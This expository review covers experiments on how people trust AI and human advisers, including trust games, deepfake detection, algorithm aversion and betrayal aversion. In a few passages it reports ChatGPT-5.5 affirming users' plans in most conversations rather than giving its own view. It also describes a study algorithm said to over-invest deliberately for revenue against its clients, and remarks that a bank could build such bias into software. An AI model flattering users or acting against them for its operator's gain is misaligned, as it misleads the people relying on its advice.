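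People treated ChatGPT less favourably than humans in every game, but this was a mistake only in the stag hunt. In the trust game, the sender needs at least 2 units back to avoid a loss. People returned 2.55 on average to human senders, so trusting a person left the sender slightly better off, while ChatGPT returned little and deserved less trust. In the stag hunt, ChatGPT always cooperated, so cooperating with it earned 8 units and refusing earned only 5. The 30 per cent who refused each gave up 3 units. Players were right to doubt that ChatGPT would choose the popular planet, and they could safely make it lower offers in the ultimatum game because it accepted them.

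Choices in the prisoner's dilemma are harder to interpret, because defecting earns more whatever the other side does. A player who defects against ChatGPT may distrust it, or may expect it to cooperate and want to exploit that. Participants rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than humans, at 2.08 against 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4. They also said they cared less about equality when ChatGPT made the decision, even though a person still received the money. Because the money went to a person, a dislike of giving money to a machine is a less likely explanation for the gap in trust, but participants may have partly overlooked the person who would receive it.

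Participants received no feedback between games, so they could not have learned where ChatGPT was reliable. They trusted it a little less across the games, which happened to be right in some and wrong in others. Earlier use of ChatGPT did not reduce this distrust.

In another version of the experiment, participants could secretly let ChatGPT decide for them. They did so 41 per cent of the time and expected others to do it too. If their caution towards ChatGPT had come from a considered belief about how it behaves, they should have been somewhat more cautious here too, because they might well be facing it. But they acted as they did towards humans. Dvorak and colleagues conclude that, when in doubt, people behave as if they were dealing with a person. The caution seems to depend on seeing the AI label. Asking participants the same question for a human and then for ChatGPT may have strengthened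 the label's effect by inviting a distinction they might not otherwise have made.

### Expecting a rational opponent

A smaller experiment seems at first to show the opposite. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a guessing game called the beauty contest. Three players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. The target can never be above 67, so nobody should choose a higher number. But if nobody does, the target can't be above 45, and so on down to zero. Players who follow this reasoning to the end, and expect the others to do the same, therefore choose zero. Most people stop much earlier, so a low choice suggests that a player expects the others to reason well.

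The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 when they knew their opponents were the chatbots ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Three students chose zero against humans, and eleven did so against the chatbots. Six of those eleven said the models could reason their way to zero, and four expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero so that all three players would share the prize.

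The students were wrong about both models: ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 each chose 50 when given the same instructions. The mistake did not cost the students any money, and a player in this game can badly misjudge an AI without finding out from the result. When two players choose 50, any whole number from 0 to 49 beats them, so a student who chose zero because she expected perfect reasoning won the full £3, as did one who guessed 40 with no theory.

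Some of the fall from 29 to 23 may reflect practice, because every student played against humans first. In one of the four sessions, this version of the game against humans was the first task of all. Without that session, the difference between the averages shrank from 6 points to 4 and was no longer statistically significant. The share choosing zero still rose, from 5.6 to 16.7 per cent, but the rise narrowly missed significance.

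The conflict with Dvorak and colleagues is smaller than the words "cooperated less" and "expected cooperation" suggest. The four students who mentioned cooperation, about 6 per cent of the sample, meant that the models would pick the same number and split a fixed prize. Unlike players in the trust game, they did not have to hand over money and hope to get it back. Someone who expects an AI to be perfectly rational and to care only about its own winnings should choose a low number in the beauty contest and send little in the trust game. That belief does not help in the coordination game, because reasoning alone cannot settle which planet to pick. Players need a shared sense of which planet stands out to people, and they may doubt that ChatGPT has it.

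Users who are confident in an AI's reasoning have good reason to follow its advice when its interests match theirs. When those interests conflict, they have reason to be more cautious, because a capable AI can do more damage by exploiting them. Samson and Zaleskiewicz's participants did not appear to make this distinction. A skill rating of 10 out of 10 raised the amount they sent by about as much for an opponent as for a partner.

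## How trust follows an adviser's accuracy

People who use an adviser repeatedly may see how often it is right, so they can judge it on more than a profile or a friendly manner. In the simplest case, the adviser makes honest mistakes that benefit nobody, so users only have to judge its ability.

### Learning from right and wrong answers

*Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) describes an online experiment in which participants tried to detect deepfakes (images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI to look genuine) with advice from an AI system. Some participants saw the advice while they were deciding, which Tejeda (2022) calls concurrent advice. Others saw it only after making their own judgement, which Tejeda calls sequential advice. Designers sometimes delay advice in the hope that people who have already thought about a case will defer less to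 a wrong answer. In this experiment, the advice improved detection, but its timing made no difference to how well participants did.

Research on face matching, in which people decide whether two photographs show the same person, suggests one possible reason. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* found that delaying the advice and showing it selectively made people follow wrong advice less often, but also reject correct advice more often. If the gains and losses roughly cancel, performance stays the same.

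The researchers used a computational model to study how trust changed during the deepfake experiment. Participants' willingness to agree with the AI depended on how much they trusted it, and their trust depended on how capable they expected it to be.

Psychologists often model this kind of learning with a simple rule:

new trust = old trust + *k* × (result − old trust)

Trust here is the user's estimate of how often the AI is right. The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *k* sets how fast she learns. The term in brackets is her surprise. If she expects the AI to be right 90 per cent of the time and *k* is 0.1, a right answer raises her estimate to 91 per cent and a wrong one lowers it to 81. A sceptic who expects 60 per cent would rise to 64 after a right answer or fall to 54 after a wrong one. A right answer raises the sceptic's trust four times as much because he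 expected less of the AI.

*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* reports a similar imbalance. Pharmacists' trust in a system that identifies pills fell by 15.80 points on average after a wrong identification and rose by only 2.98 after a correct one. This difference, which the researchers call a negativity bias, may not be an overreaction, because under the rule above, someone who expected the system to be right 84 per cent of the time would also react about 5.3 times as strongly to an error as to a success. At these average rates, and without any apology or correction, five or six correct identifications would make up for one mistake.

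The pharmacists' reactions also became smaller as they gained experience, which is sensible. If someone expects an adviser to be right 90 per cent of the time, one error should lower that expectation to about 82 per cent if it is based on ten past cases, but only to 89 per cent if it is based on a hundred.

All this assumes that the user finds out whether the advice was right. Often she can only compare it with her own opinion. Suppose there are two possible answers, she is right 60 per cent of the time, the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree in 58 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent if the AI guessed at random. An excellent adviser and a useless one therefore look much alike to her, and if she counts every disagreement as the AI's error, she will badly underrate the excellent one.

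People who know the subject can be better at telling right advice from wrong. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, clinicians, most of them nurses, rated their trust in an AI system's recommendations for 21 written cases. They trusted the wrong recommendations much less than the right ones, even before learning which were which. Their trust declined over one series of cases but held fairly steady over another, so a series that includes errors does not always reduce trust.

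Users who can't tell good advice from bad may rely on what they expect of AI in general. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read transcripts from a game show and judged who was lying, with help from AI advisers of high or low quality. Those who relied on a poor adviser without knowing how poor it was detected lies less well than they could have alone, partly because of their expectations of AI. Their performance recovered once they learned the adviser's true accuracy. A good adviser helped participants whether or not they knew its accuracy.

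People consider more than an adviser's accuracy. In an experiment with 400 participants, *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* (2025) found that people's dependence on a deepfake detector also varied with the risk they perceived and with what the AI predicted. That can be reasonable, because missing a fake and rejecting a genuine recording may cause very different amounts of harm.

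### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found evidence that people forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a machine's, a tendency they called algorithm aversion. Participants chose whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's forecasts or to a human's, either their own or another participant's. The forecasts covered topics such as MBA students' performance and US air traffic. The researchers varied how much of the past performance participants saw before choosing. Participants who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even when it had done better than the human, and they lost confidence in it faster after an error. This is poor calibration, because people used the algorithm less after seeing evidence that it was better.

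Later findings were mixed. Logg and colleagues (2019) found that participants who had not yet seen any results preferred advice from an algorithm to advice from a person, a preference researchers call algorithm appreciation. Studies in which participants choose between an algorithm and their own judgement are also hard to interpret, because overconfidence can look like a dislike of machines.

In an investment experiment with 114 participants at the University of Mannheim, the student in each session with the best score on a test of financial knowledge and numeracy became the fund manager. In each of ten blocks, the other participants chose whether the manager or an algorithm would invest for them, then watched what both did before choosing again. The manager and the algorithm each made six choices per block between a bond that paid €3 and a stock that paid either €5 or €1. The stock's chance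 of paying €5 was 70 per cent in some blocks and 30 per cent in others, and neither the manager nor the algorithm knew which. Even an investor who knew would have picked the asset that paid less 30 per cent of the time, so participants saw many unavoidable mistakes.

The algorithm made the best use of the evidence and earned on average €0.58 more per block than the human managers. A well-informed investor would therefore have chosen it when the fees were equal, and whichever was cheaper when the fees differed by €1 or more. When the fees differed, over 80 per cent of participants chose the cheaper option. When the fees were equal, 56 per cent chose the algorithm at first, 44 per cent in the middle of the experiment and 63 per cent by the end.

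Participants did not punish the algorithm more harshly than the human for its mistakes. An extra euro earned by either one changed their choices by about the same amount. But they judged both by results, without considering whether a decision had been sensible when it was made. That made it hard to separate skill from luck, and may explain why more than a third still chose the human at the end. The difference from the earlier findings may also arise partly because the choice was about investing, where people expect even good investors to lose money sometimes.

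In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, Merkle (2025) reports three experiments with real money in which 1,176 participants received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional and were free to ignore them. Those advised by ChatGPT followed the recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. Yet when participants could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. Merkle's explanation is that people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations.

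Seeing interim results for their investments weakened participants' preference for AI. Merkle argues that the results distracted them from the quality of the recommendations. As in Mannheim, more information about outcomes did not simply bring trust closer to the adviser's ability. The people who followed ChatGPT more often may have been responding to better advice or only to better writing, so it is hard to say whether they were right to follow it.

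People also compare an adviser with themselves. Maier, Menold and McComb (2022), in *The Relationship Between Performance and Trust in AI in E-Finance*, had 45 people invest small sums over 30 simulated days, either in stocks they picked or through an AI. The gap between the AI's return and their own moderately predicted changes in the amount they gave the AI, while either return alone predicted little. The AI was unusually hard to learn about, because its chance of doing worse than a participant equalled the share of her money she had just given it, so giving it more after a good day made it more likely to do worse than her. If it beat her and trailed her by similar margins, the best share to give it was a quarter, and giving it half brought no gain.

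*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cautions that when experiments record people's answers before and after advice, the size of the change shows only how much they trust the machine relative to themselves.

### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

The users described so far had to choose between the adviser's answer and another one, but people can also decline to answer, which is often wise when nobody has good information. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still decline when an AI offers them an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some of them could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers picked details that online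 texts were unlikely to mention, and the model got them wrong almost every time.

People without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions in the first experiment and 44 per cent in the second. Those who could consult AI declined 6 and 3 per cent.

The other three experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. On those terms, a person should answer only if she thinks she is more likely to be right than wrong. One of these experiments had 843 participants, and those playing for money saw a reminder of the payments at every question. The table gives that experiment's results, with the last two columns calculated from the published averages.

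| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong | Average earnings per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% | – |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% | −0.5 cents |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% | – |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% | −6 cents |

Under this rule, people without AI lost an average of about 3 cents over six questions, and people with it lost about 36 cents. But when money was at stake, people with AI consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and were right more often. The advice was no better, so the improvement must have come from the participants. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI had reduced people's willingness to use their own judgement, but not their capacity to use it.

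The researchers had predicted that money would have less effect on people's willingness to decline to answer questions when they had access to AI. None of the three experiments supported this. Where money made people decline more often, the increase was similar with and without AI. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, and the results were much the same. With money at stake, people who saw the advice declined 7 per cent of the questions, while those who did not see it declined 39 per cent.

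One of the experiments also asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, people without AI reported an average confidence of 29.6 and answered 28 per cent of the questions correctly, although they declined to answer some. Those with AI reported an average confidence of 75.9 and answered 10 per cent correctly.

Some of this was reasonable. Participants got no feedback on their answers, and AI systems often do well on questions about films. All three stronger models that the researchers tried, including GPT-5.5, failed on the hardest question but were frequently right on the others. Someone who thought the AI was right three times out of four had good reason to answer, even with 10 cents at risk.

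But participants had one usable warning, their own knowledge. Across the experiments without money at stake, people got 27.5 per cent of the questions right without AI and 9.2 per cent with it. So on at least 18 of every 100 questions, people with AI missed an answer they could have reached without it. Some probably abandoned an answer they had in mind, and others may never have tried to remember. No one has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right, though doing so would often be sensible in that case.

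### Answers and reasons

A user who cannot check an answer may still be able to judge the reasons for it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people prefer an AI adviser that shares their conclusion or one that shares their values. In the study, 121 people completed a questionnaire about values and were then given eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers.

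In one of their illustrations, a parent has to choose between a promotion and more time with the children. For a parent who cares most about the people close to her, the replies would be:

| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shares her decision and values | Keep the family time | Being present is how she cares for her children |
| Shares only her decision | Keep the family time | Saying no now leaves her free for a bigger offer later |
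| Shares only her values | Take the promotion | The extra money will help her care for them in the long run |

When participants chose which adviser to ask, 40 per cent of their choices went to the one that shared only their values, about 31 per cent to the one that shared both their values and their decision, and 29 per cent to the one that shared only their decision. Random choice would have given each a third, so the preference was clear but modest. Participants may have preferred an adviser with the same values and a different conclusion because it offered something new to think about. The researchers inferred each participant's favoured decision from the questionnaire, so some people may have agreed with the recommendation that supposedly went against their values.

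The preference weakened when participants imagined using the same advisers for new tasks. The adviser that shared both their decision and their values became more popular, though none of the three was consistently the favourite. Participants also became more cautious as the AI got more control. They rejected all three advisers in 12 per cent of choices about whom to consult, and in 38 per cent of choices about which adviser could act on their behalf.

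These dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether attending to reasons makes people's trust better calibrated. An adviser that knows what a user cares about can also easily express the same values. In the example, the same concern for the children supports both staying at home and taking the promotion. A salesman could use that concern to sell either a cheap product or an expensive one.

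### Rated trust and actual decisions

People can also think highly of an adviser without letting that change what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, while others had no adviser. Participants with an adviser knew whether it was supposed to be an AI or a human. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

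Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy than the human advisers by 0.92 standard deviations, a large difference in this kind of research. They also found it more rational and more convincing. But the differences in their average pledges were not statistically significant. They pledged £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. A moderate effect is still possible, because the published figures imply that the AI could have reduced donations by as much as £10, or raised them by about £1, compared with no advice.

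The conversations help to explain the result. The AI wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers, gave more facts and more often explained its recommendations. But it also affirmed what people were planning to do in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for humans, and people have little reason to change a plan that their adviser mostly approves of, however much they trust the adviser. Neither kind of adviser challenged people more than occasionally. When advisers suggested an amount, the averages were almost the same, at £36.70 from the AI and £35.90 from humans.

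When the researchers put the donation decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, so it did not already share people's views. In conversation it recommended donating far less, which Maier, Wong and colleagues attribute to its accommodating the user's point of view.

The human advisers were an imperfect comparison, because only 64 per cent of the participants who talked to a person believed they had. The donation results and the difference in rated trust remained when the researchers excluded those who thought they were talking to an AI.

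Impressions of an adviser's trustworthiness can also have little effect on what people do when there is a right answer. *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness* used animated human faces that looked more or less trustworthy to advise people on which way a cloud of dots was moving. People's judgements about the dots did not depend much on how trustworthy the face looked.

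In Merkle's experiments, by contrast, people followed the AI's financial recommendations more often than the professional's. Participants in the donation experiment had less advice to follow, because they had already said what they wanted to do and the AI usually agreed. Their ratings of the AI may partly reflect that agreement. With both AI and human advisers, participants who found their adviser more agreeable also tended to find it less manipulative.

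## Fear of betrayal by human and algorithmic financial advisers

A bad recommendation costs a customer the same whether her adviser made an honest mistake or wanted the commission. Because of betrayal aversion, she may mind the loss more if the adviser wanted the commission, and she may avoid an adviser who would have made her money. It is less clear whether people feel the same way about software.

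### What people demand before they trust a person

Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, measured betrayal aversion with a simplified trust game. The trustor could take a sure $10 or trust a stranger, who then chose between two outcomes. The fair choice gave each of them $15, while the selfish one gave the trustor $8 and the stranger $22. A trustor who cares only about expected money should trust if the chance *p* of a fair stranger satisfies

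15*p* + 8(1 − *p*) ≥ 10, or *p* ≥ (10 − 8)/(15 − 8) ≈ 29%

Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked each trustor for the lowest chance of the fair outcome at which she would take the risk, rather than for a yes or no. If the share of fair strangers in her session reached that number, she took the risk with the stranger assigned to her; otherwise, she got her $10. Nobody could gain by misstating the number, because overstating it could shut her out of a risk she wanted to take and understating it could commit her to one she didn't.

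Other participants faced the same payoffs, but a draw from an urn decided the outcome. Some of them played alone. For the rest, a second person still received the stranger's share, in case people's choices depended on what somebody else would get.

| What decided the outcome | Who else got money | Average lowest acceptable chance |
|---|---|---|
| The urn | Nobody | 37% |
| The urn | Another participant | 32% |
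| Another participant | That participant | 54% |

People required at least a close to break-even chance of a good outcome when a draw from the urn decided the result, and nearly twice that chance when a person decided it. Someone with the average threshold of 54 per cent would refuse to trust a stranger even if half of all strangers were fair, and would lose $1.50 on average by refusing.

The thresholds also give a rough dollar estimate of how much people dislike betrayal. A trustor who is undecided at 54 per cent treats the bad outcome as if it paid $4.13 instead of $8, because 0.54 × 15 + 0.46 × 4.13 = 10. For her, being cheated is like losing another $3.87. At the urn's threshold of 32 per cent, the same calculation gives an extra loss of only 35 cents.

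These averages come from groups of 25 to 31 people, but *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) reported the same reluctance in six countries, including Brazil, China and Oman. The size of the effect is less certain, because people may have demanded better odds from strangers than from an urn only because they expected better odds from them. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) removed that difference by asking 56 students for the lowest odds they would accept from a person and from chance, when they knew that both odds came from the same pool of decisions. The average thresholds were 53.5 per cent for a person and 49.4 per cent for chance, a gap of 4 points instead of 22. Individual students differed widely, with 45 per cent demanding better odds from a person, 32 per cent demanding better odds from chance, and 23 per cent demanding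 the same from both.

### The same conflict of interest in a person and a program

*Till Tech Do Us Part* (Kormylo, Adjerid and colleagues, 2025) tested whether betrayal aversion extends to algorithms. Kormylo's doctoral dissertation, *A Jagged Little Pill* (2023), describes an earlier version of the study in detail. In the main experiment, 275 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online job marketplace, joined a video call and played 40 paid rounds in an experimental financial market. In each round they either decided for themselves how much to put into a risky asset or let an adviser decide.

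For some participants the adviser was Brandon, a business student who appeared on the call in professional dress. For others it was an algorithm, shown as a graphic on the screen. The same formula produced the advice in both cases, and Brandon only submitted it.

After ten rounds, some participants read that the adviser was paid according to how often it invested, and would occasionally over-invest on purpose even when it was not confident the market was good. Others read that the adviser occasionally made accidental errors, and a control group read no warning. Both warnings said that the problem increased the participant's risk and accounted for a small share of past losses, but only the first gave the adviser a selfish motive. If people disliked the risk itself, both warnings should have put them off using the adviser. The table shows how often each group used the adviser over the remaining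 30 rounds.

| | No warning | Warning of accidental errors | Warning of self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human adviser | 45% | 45% | 29% |
| Algorithm | 41% | 49% | 46% |

The warning of self-interest cut use of Brandon, the human adviser, by 16 percentage points, and the effect lasted for all 30 rounds. Use of the algorithm dipped briefly after the same warning and then recovered. Kormylo had predicted some aversion to the algorithm too, because earlier research had found that people apply social rules to computers without thinking.

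A well-informed participant who wanted to earn as much as possible would have used the adviser in nearly every round, whatever warning she had read. In a trial before the experiment, the formula earned 65 per cent more than volunteers who invested for themselves. Participants knew that the adviser had done better than people investing alone, and the losses described in the warning were already part of that record. Yet even without a warning, participants used either adviser less than half the time. Fear of betrayal increased underreliance on Brandon, but most of the underreliance had other causes.

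*Till Tech Do Us Part* puts the cost of this fear at 20 per cent of later earnings. In Kormylo's account, Brandon's clients averaged $10.29 without a warning, and people who read about his self-interest ended with $2.15 less. The evidence for this loss (p = .07) is weaker than the evidence for the change in behaviour. Some of the loss may be luck, because people who read about Brandon's accidental errors also ended with about $1.50 less, although they used him just as often as the control group.

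The contrast between Brandon and the algorithm is also imprecise. The warning's effect on use differed by 21 points between the two advisers, but by only 18 after Kormylo adjusted for participants' backgrounds. Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the adjusted one about 8% of the time. The published figures are also consistent with the warning reducing use of the algorithm by up to 8 points.

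A follow-up with 123 students, run with a different human adviser in a laboratory that bans deception, makes the result more convincing. The warning of self-interest lowered use of the human by 12 points and raised use of the algorithm by 8. Neither change was conclusive alone, but the difference between them was statistically significant (p = .03). Students with the human adviser again lost about $2, this time 11 per cent of their earnings.

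### Whether intentions explain the difference

People may fear betrayal less from an algorithmic adviser than from a human one because a program has no intentions for them to resent. A brain-imaging study by Aimone and others, reviewed in *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019), supports this explanation. Participants made 41 choices about trusting a human partner and 41 in which a computer's random draw decided the outcome. They trusted in 49 per cent of the choices with a human and 63 per cent of those with the computer. Generosity cannot explain the gap, because another person received the partner's share of the money in both cases. Men accounted for most of the gap.

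*Beneficial Betrayal Aversion* (Aimone and Houser, 2011) shows that people want to avoid finding out that their own partner has betrayed them. Investors in a game could split $10 equally with a partner or trust the partner to divide $30, either equally or in a selfish way that left the investor with $2. In the ordinary game, 65 per cent of investors trusted their partner. That share rose to 92 per cent when each investor's payment was drawn at random from all the partners' decisions, so that investors could still lose money through someone's selfishness but would never know whether their own partner had cheated them.

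In both experiments the computer was a kind of lottery, with nothing to gain from the outcome. But people were warned that Kormylo's algorithm earned revenue by investing and would intentionally over-invest. They may have kept using it because they didn't feel betrayed, but they may also have failed to take in the warning.

Their answers after the game point towards the second possibility. On a five-point scale, the warning of self-interest raised people's average concern about being misled by Brandon from 3.1 to 3.8. For the algorithm, the average was 3.3 with or without the warning. Someone who believed that an algorithm would deliberately act against her, but didn't resent it, should still have worried more about being misled after the warning.

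The wording may have contributed. Participants read that Brandon's own pay depended on how often he invested. In the algorithm version, they read that investment algorithms like this one are designed to earn revenue, which sounds like a general fact about such products, and they were not told who received the revenue. By contrast, Samson and Zaleskiewicz's participants were told plainly that an AI "opponent" wanted the best for itself, and they trusted it less than a selfish human. Brandon had also met his clients on a video call, and Kormylo suggests that this social contact may have made a betrayal by him feel worse. A betrayal by a chatbot that talks like a person and remembers its customers might also feel worse than one by a graphic on a screen.

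In *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) challenge the assumption that dealing with a person makes people more cautious. They gave each of 75 students $5 and told them the exact odds of a good outcome. Each student decided whether to trust a stranger with the money, who would return either $10 or nothing, and whether to enter a lottery with the same odds and prizes.

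| Chance of getting $10 | Choice with the higher expected value | Trusted the stranger | Entered the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | Keep the $5 | 54.3% | 28.6% |
| 80% | Take the risk | 70.0% | 77.5% |

When the odds were poor, students were almost twice as willing to risk their money on a person as on a lottery. Fetchenhauer and Dunning accept that people dislike betrayal, but argue that people dislike showing distrust even more once they face a particular person. In one of their earlier experiments, over 60 per cent of people trusted a partner already assigned to them, compared with about 35 per cent when they would get a partner only if they decided to trust. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's participants had not yet committed themselves to anyone when they named the odds they would accept, so refusing may have felt less rude.

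Kindness is another possible reason, because a student who kept the $5 left the stranger with nothing, while Bohnet and Zeckhauser's strangers got $10 even if nobody trusted them. But kindness should also have made trusting more popular than the lottery at the good odds, and trusting was not more popular there.

If Fetchenhauer and Dunning are right, replacing a person with a machine removes both the fear of betrayal, which discourages trust, and the feeling that saying no is rude, which encourages it. Brandon's clients also faced a direct choice about a particular person, yet the warning deterred many of them. Perhaps it gave them a polite reason to refuse, or turning him down for one round of 30 did not feel like an insult.

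The airbag studies are harder to reconcile with the idea that betrayal needs intentions. Koehler and Gershoff (2003) asked people to choose between two cars. In a serious accident, the driver of the first had a 2 per cent chance of dying. The driver of the second had a 1 per cent chance, plus a 0.01 per cent chance that the airbag itself would kill someone who would otherwise have survived. In 10,000 serious accidents, that makes 200 deaths with the first car and 101 with the second. Kormylo reports that only 32.6 per cent of people chose the safer car, and Koehler and Gershoff found similar results for smoke alarms and vaccines.

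An airbag has no motives, but Koehler and Gershoff argue that people feel betrayed when it causes the harm they bought it to prevent. Their participants judged treason by a military officer to be a worse betrayal than treason by an orchestra conductor. On this view, the sense of betrayal depends on whether the adviser, human or not, has a duty to protect the user. Horror at the thought of being killed by one's own airbag may also have put people off the safer product, since Aimone and colleagues cite later work in which positive imagery made people more willing to accept it.

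The two accounts imply different reactions to AI advisers. If betrayal aversion depends on intentions, people should feel little of it towards any program they regard as a tool. If it depends on a duty to protect, they may tolerate a trading algorithm that takes a cut but stop using a fraud detector that once helped a thief, even if it blocks far more fraud than it causes. Kormylo suggests that people might still fear betrayal by algorithms where their physical safety is at risk. The experiment cannot show which account is right, because its algorithm was meant to make money and had no protective role.

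### When the missing fear helps and when it costs

Betrayal aversion has no benefit for someone who knows the odds and cares only about money. In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game, such a person should take the risk if the chance of a fair outcome is above 29 per cent, whether a person or a random draw decides it. Suppose 40 per cent of advisers are fair. A user who treats an adviser like a random draw and requires a 32 per cent chance of fair treatment will take the risk and receive $10.80 on average. A user who requires a 54 per cent chance will refuse and get $10. Both users would take the risk if 90 per cent of advisers were fair, and both would refuse if only 10 per cent were.

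Fear can save a user money when she overestimates how many advisers are fair. Suppose both users believe that half of all advisers are fair, but the true figure is 20 per cent. The less fearful user accepts and receives $9.40 on average, while the fearful one keeps her $10. Her high threshold gives her a margin of safety against such errors, though it costs her money if betrayal is rare.

Betrayal was rare in Kormylo's market, and the adviser was worth using despite it, so people lost nothing by ignoring the algorithm's conflict of interest. The experiment never raised the rate of betrayal, so it cannot show whether they would have tolerated repeated losses. If the algorithm had over-invested often enough to make its advice worse than their own decisions, they would have done better to avoid it, as others avoided Brandon.

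The rate of betrayal may depend on how users feel about it. Aimone and Houser ran another version of their game in which partners also knew that investors would never find out who had cheated them. The share of partners who cheated rose from 66 to 85 per cent, and the average return from trusting fell from $6.38 to $3.91, less than the $5 an investor could keep by refusing. Aimone and Houser conclude that fear of betrayal benefits the group, because partners cheat less when they expect to hurt someone's feelings.

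The investors partly protected themselves, as only 59 per cent of them trusted their partners in this version, compared with 92 per cent when the partners did not know. They could not learn of a personal betrayal in either case, so they were probably reacting to worse odds. Users of an AI adviser can protect themselves in this way only if they realise that the operator's incentives have changed. Yet even a warning about the conflict of interest did not make Kormylo's participants more worried about being misled.

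In Kormylo's main experiment, admitting a conflict of interest reduced use of the human adviser by more than a third but did not reduce use of the algorithm. A bank that saw its own customers react this way would have a commercial reason to stop paying its staff commission and build the same bias into its software.

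## Twenty rounds with a partner that sometimes keeps the money

Kormylo's participants kept using an algorithm after reading that it would sometimes act against them, but its advice still made them money. An AI that repeatedly costs people money is a harder test of their tolerance. In *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?* (Tan, Li and Wu, 2025), 148 people played 20 rounds of a trust game with each of six partners. Three partners were labelled human and three AI, and each had its own picture. Under each label, one partner had a 25 per cent chance of returning money, one a 50 per cent chance and one a 75 per cent chance. A program drew the outcome at random each round, and participants did not know the odds. The researchers varied the order of the partners so that order would not favour either label.

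The odds were the same under both labels, so a well-informed participant would have treated a human and an AI with the same return rate alike. Participants invested equally in both at first, but over the rounds they came to invest more often in the AI partners. The difference arose after losses, when participants were less likely to stop investing if the partner that kept the money was an AI. After a partner returned the money, the label did not affect participants' next choice.

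The researchers also fitted a curve to how investment changed over the 20 rounds. With human partners, investment fell more steeply the less often the partner returned money, as it should. With AI partners, the return rate had no significant effect on the curve. The fitted curve also levelled off higher for AI at all three return rates, although these final levels are extrapolated from only 20 rounds.

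The weak response to an AI's return rate matters more for calibration than the higher level of investment. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* (Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues, 2025) combined 68 studies with 8,285 participants and found that the partner's return rate was by far the strongest influence on how investment changed between the first and last rounds. All the partners in those studies were human or humanlike. Tan and colleagues' participants followed this pattern with human partners but much less clearly with AI ones. They may still have invested more in AI partners that returned more, because a non-significant result doesn't rule out a small effect.

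### How one loss changes the next decision

To find out what was behind the difference, Tan and colleagues used a reinforcement-learning model, which describes how someone adjusts her choices after good and bad results. A simple version uses the same rule as for learning from an adviser's right and wrong answers. After each investment, the player updates *V*, her estimate of the chance that her partner will return the money:

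new *V* = *V* + *a*(*r* − *V*)

Here *r* is 1 if the partner returns the money and 0 if it doesn't, and the learning rate *a* can be different after gains than after losses.

Suppose she starts at *V* = 0.5 and the partner keeps her money. If her learning rate for losses is 0.3, her estimate falls by 0.3 × 0.5, to 0.35. If the rate is 0.1, it falls only to 0.45. Two players who start with the same estimate can therefore have different estimates after the same loss.

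The model also has to turn the estimate into a choice. People don't always pick the option that looks better, so the model includes a "temperature", which sets how random their choices are. Suppose the player can keep $1 or invest it, and gets $2 back if the partner returns the money. Investing is then worth 2*V* dollars on average, and the chance that she invests is

1 / (1 + e^(−(2*V* − 1)/*T*))

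where *T* is the temperature. At *V* = 0.5, investing and keeping are worth the same, so she invests half the time whatever her temperature. At other values, a low temperature means that she nearly always takes the better option, while a high one keeps her closer to tossing a coin. The table shows how likely she is to invest again after a loss in the first round.

| | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 0.4 |
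|---|---|---|
| Learning rate for losses 0.3 | 18% | 32% |
| Learning rate for losses 0.1 | 38% | 44% |

Tan and colleagues fitted their model to participants' choices and found both differences. With AI partners, people learned more slowly from losses and chose more randomly. Their learning from gains and their starting expectations did not differ significantly between the labels. The values in the table are only illustrative, but they show why either change would make people less likely to stop after a loss.

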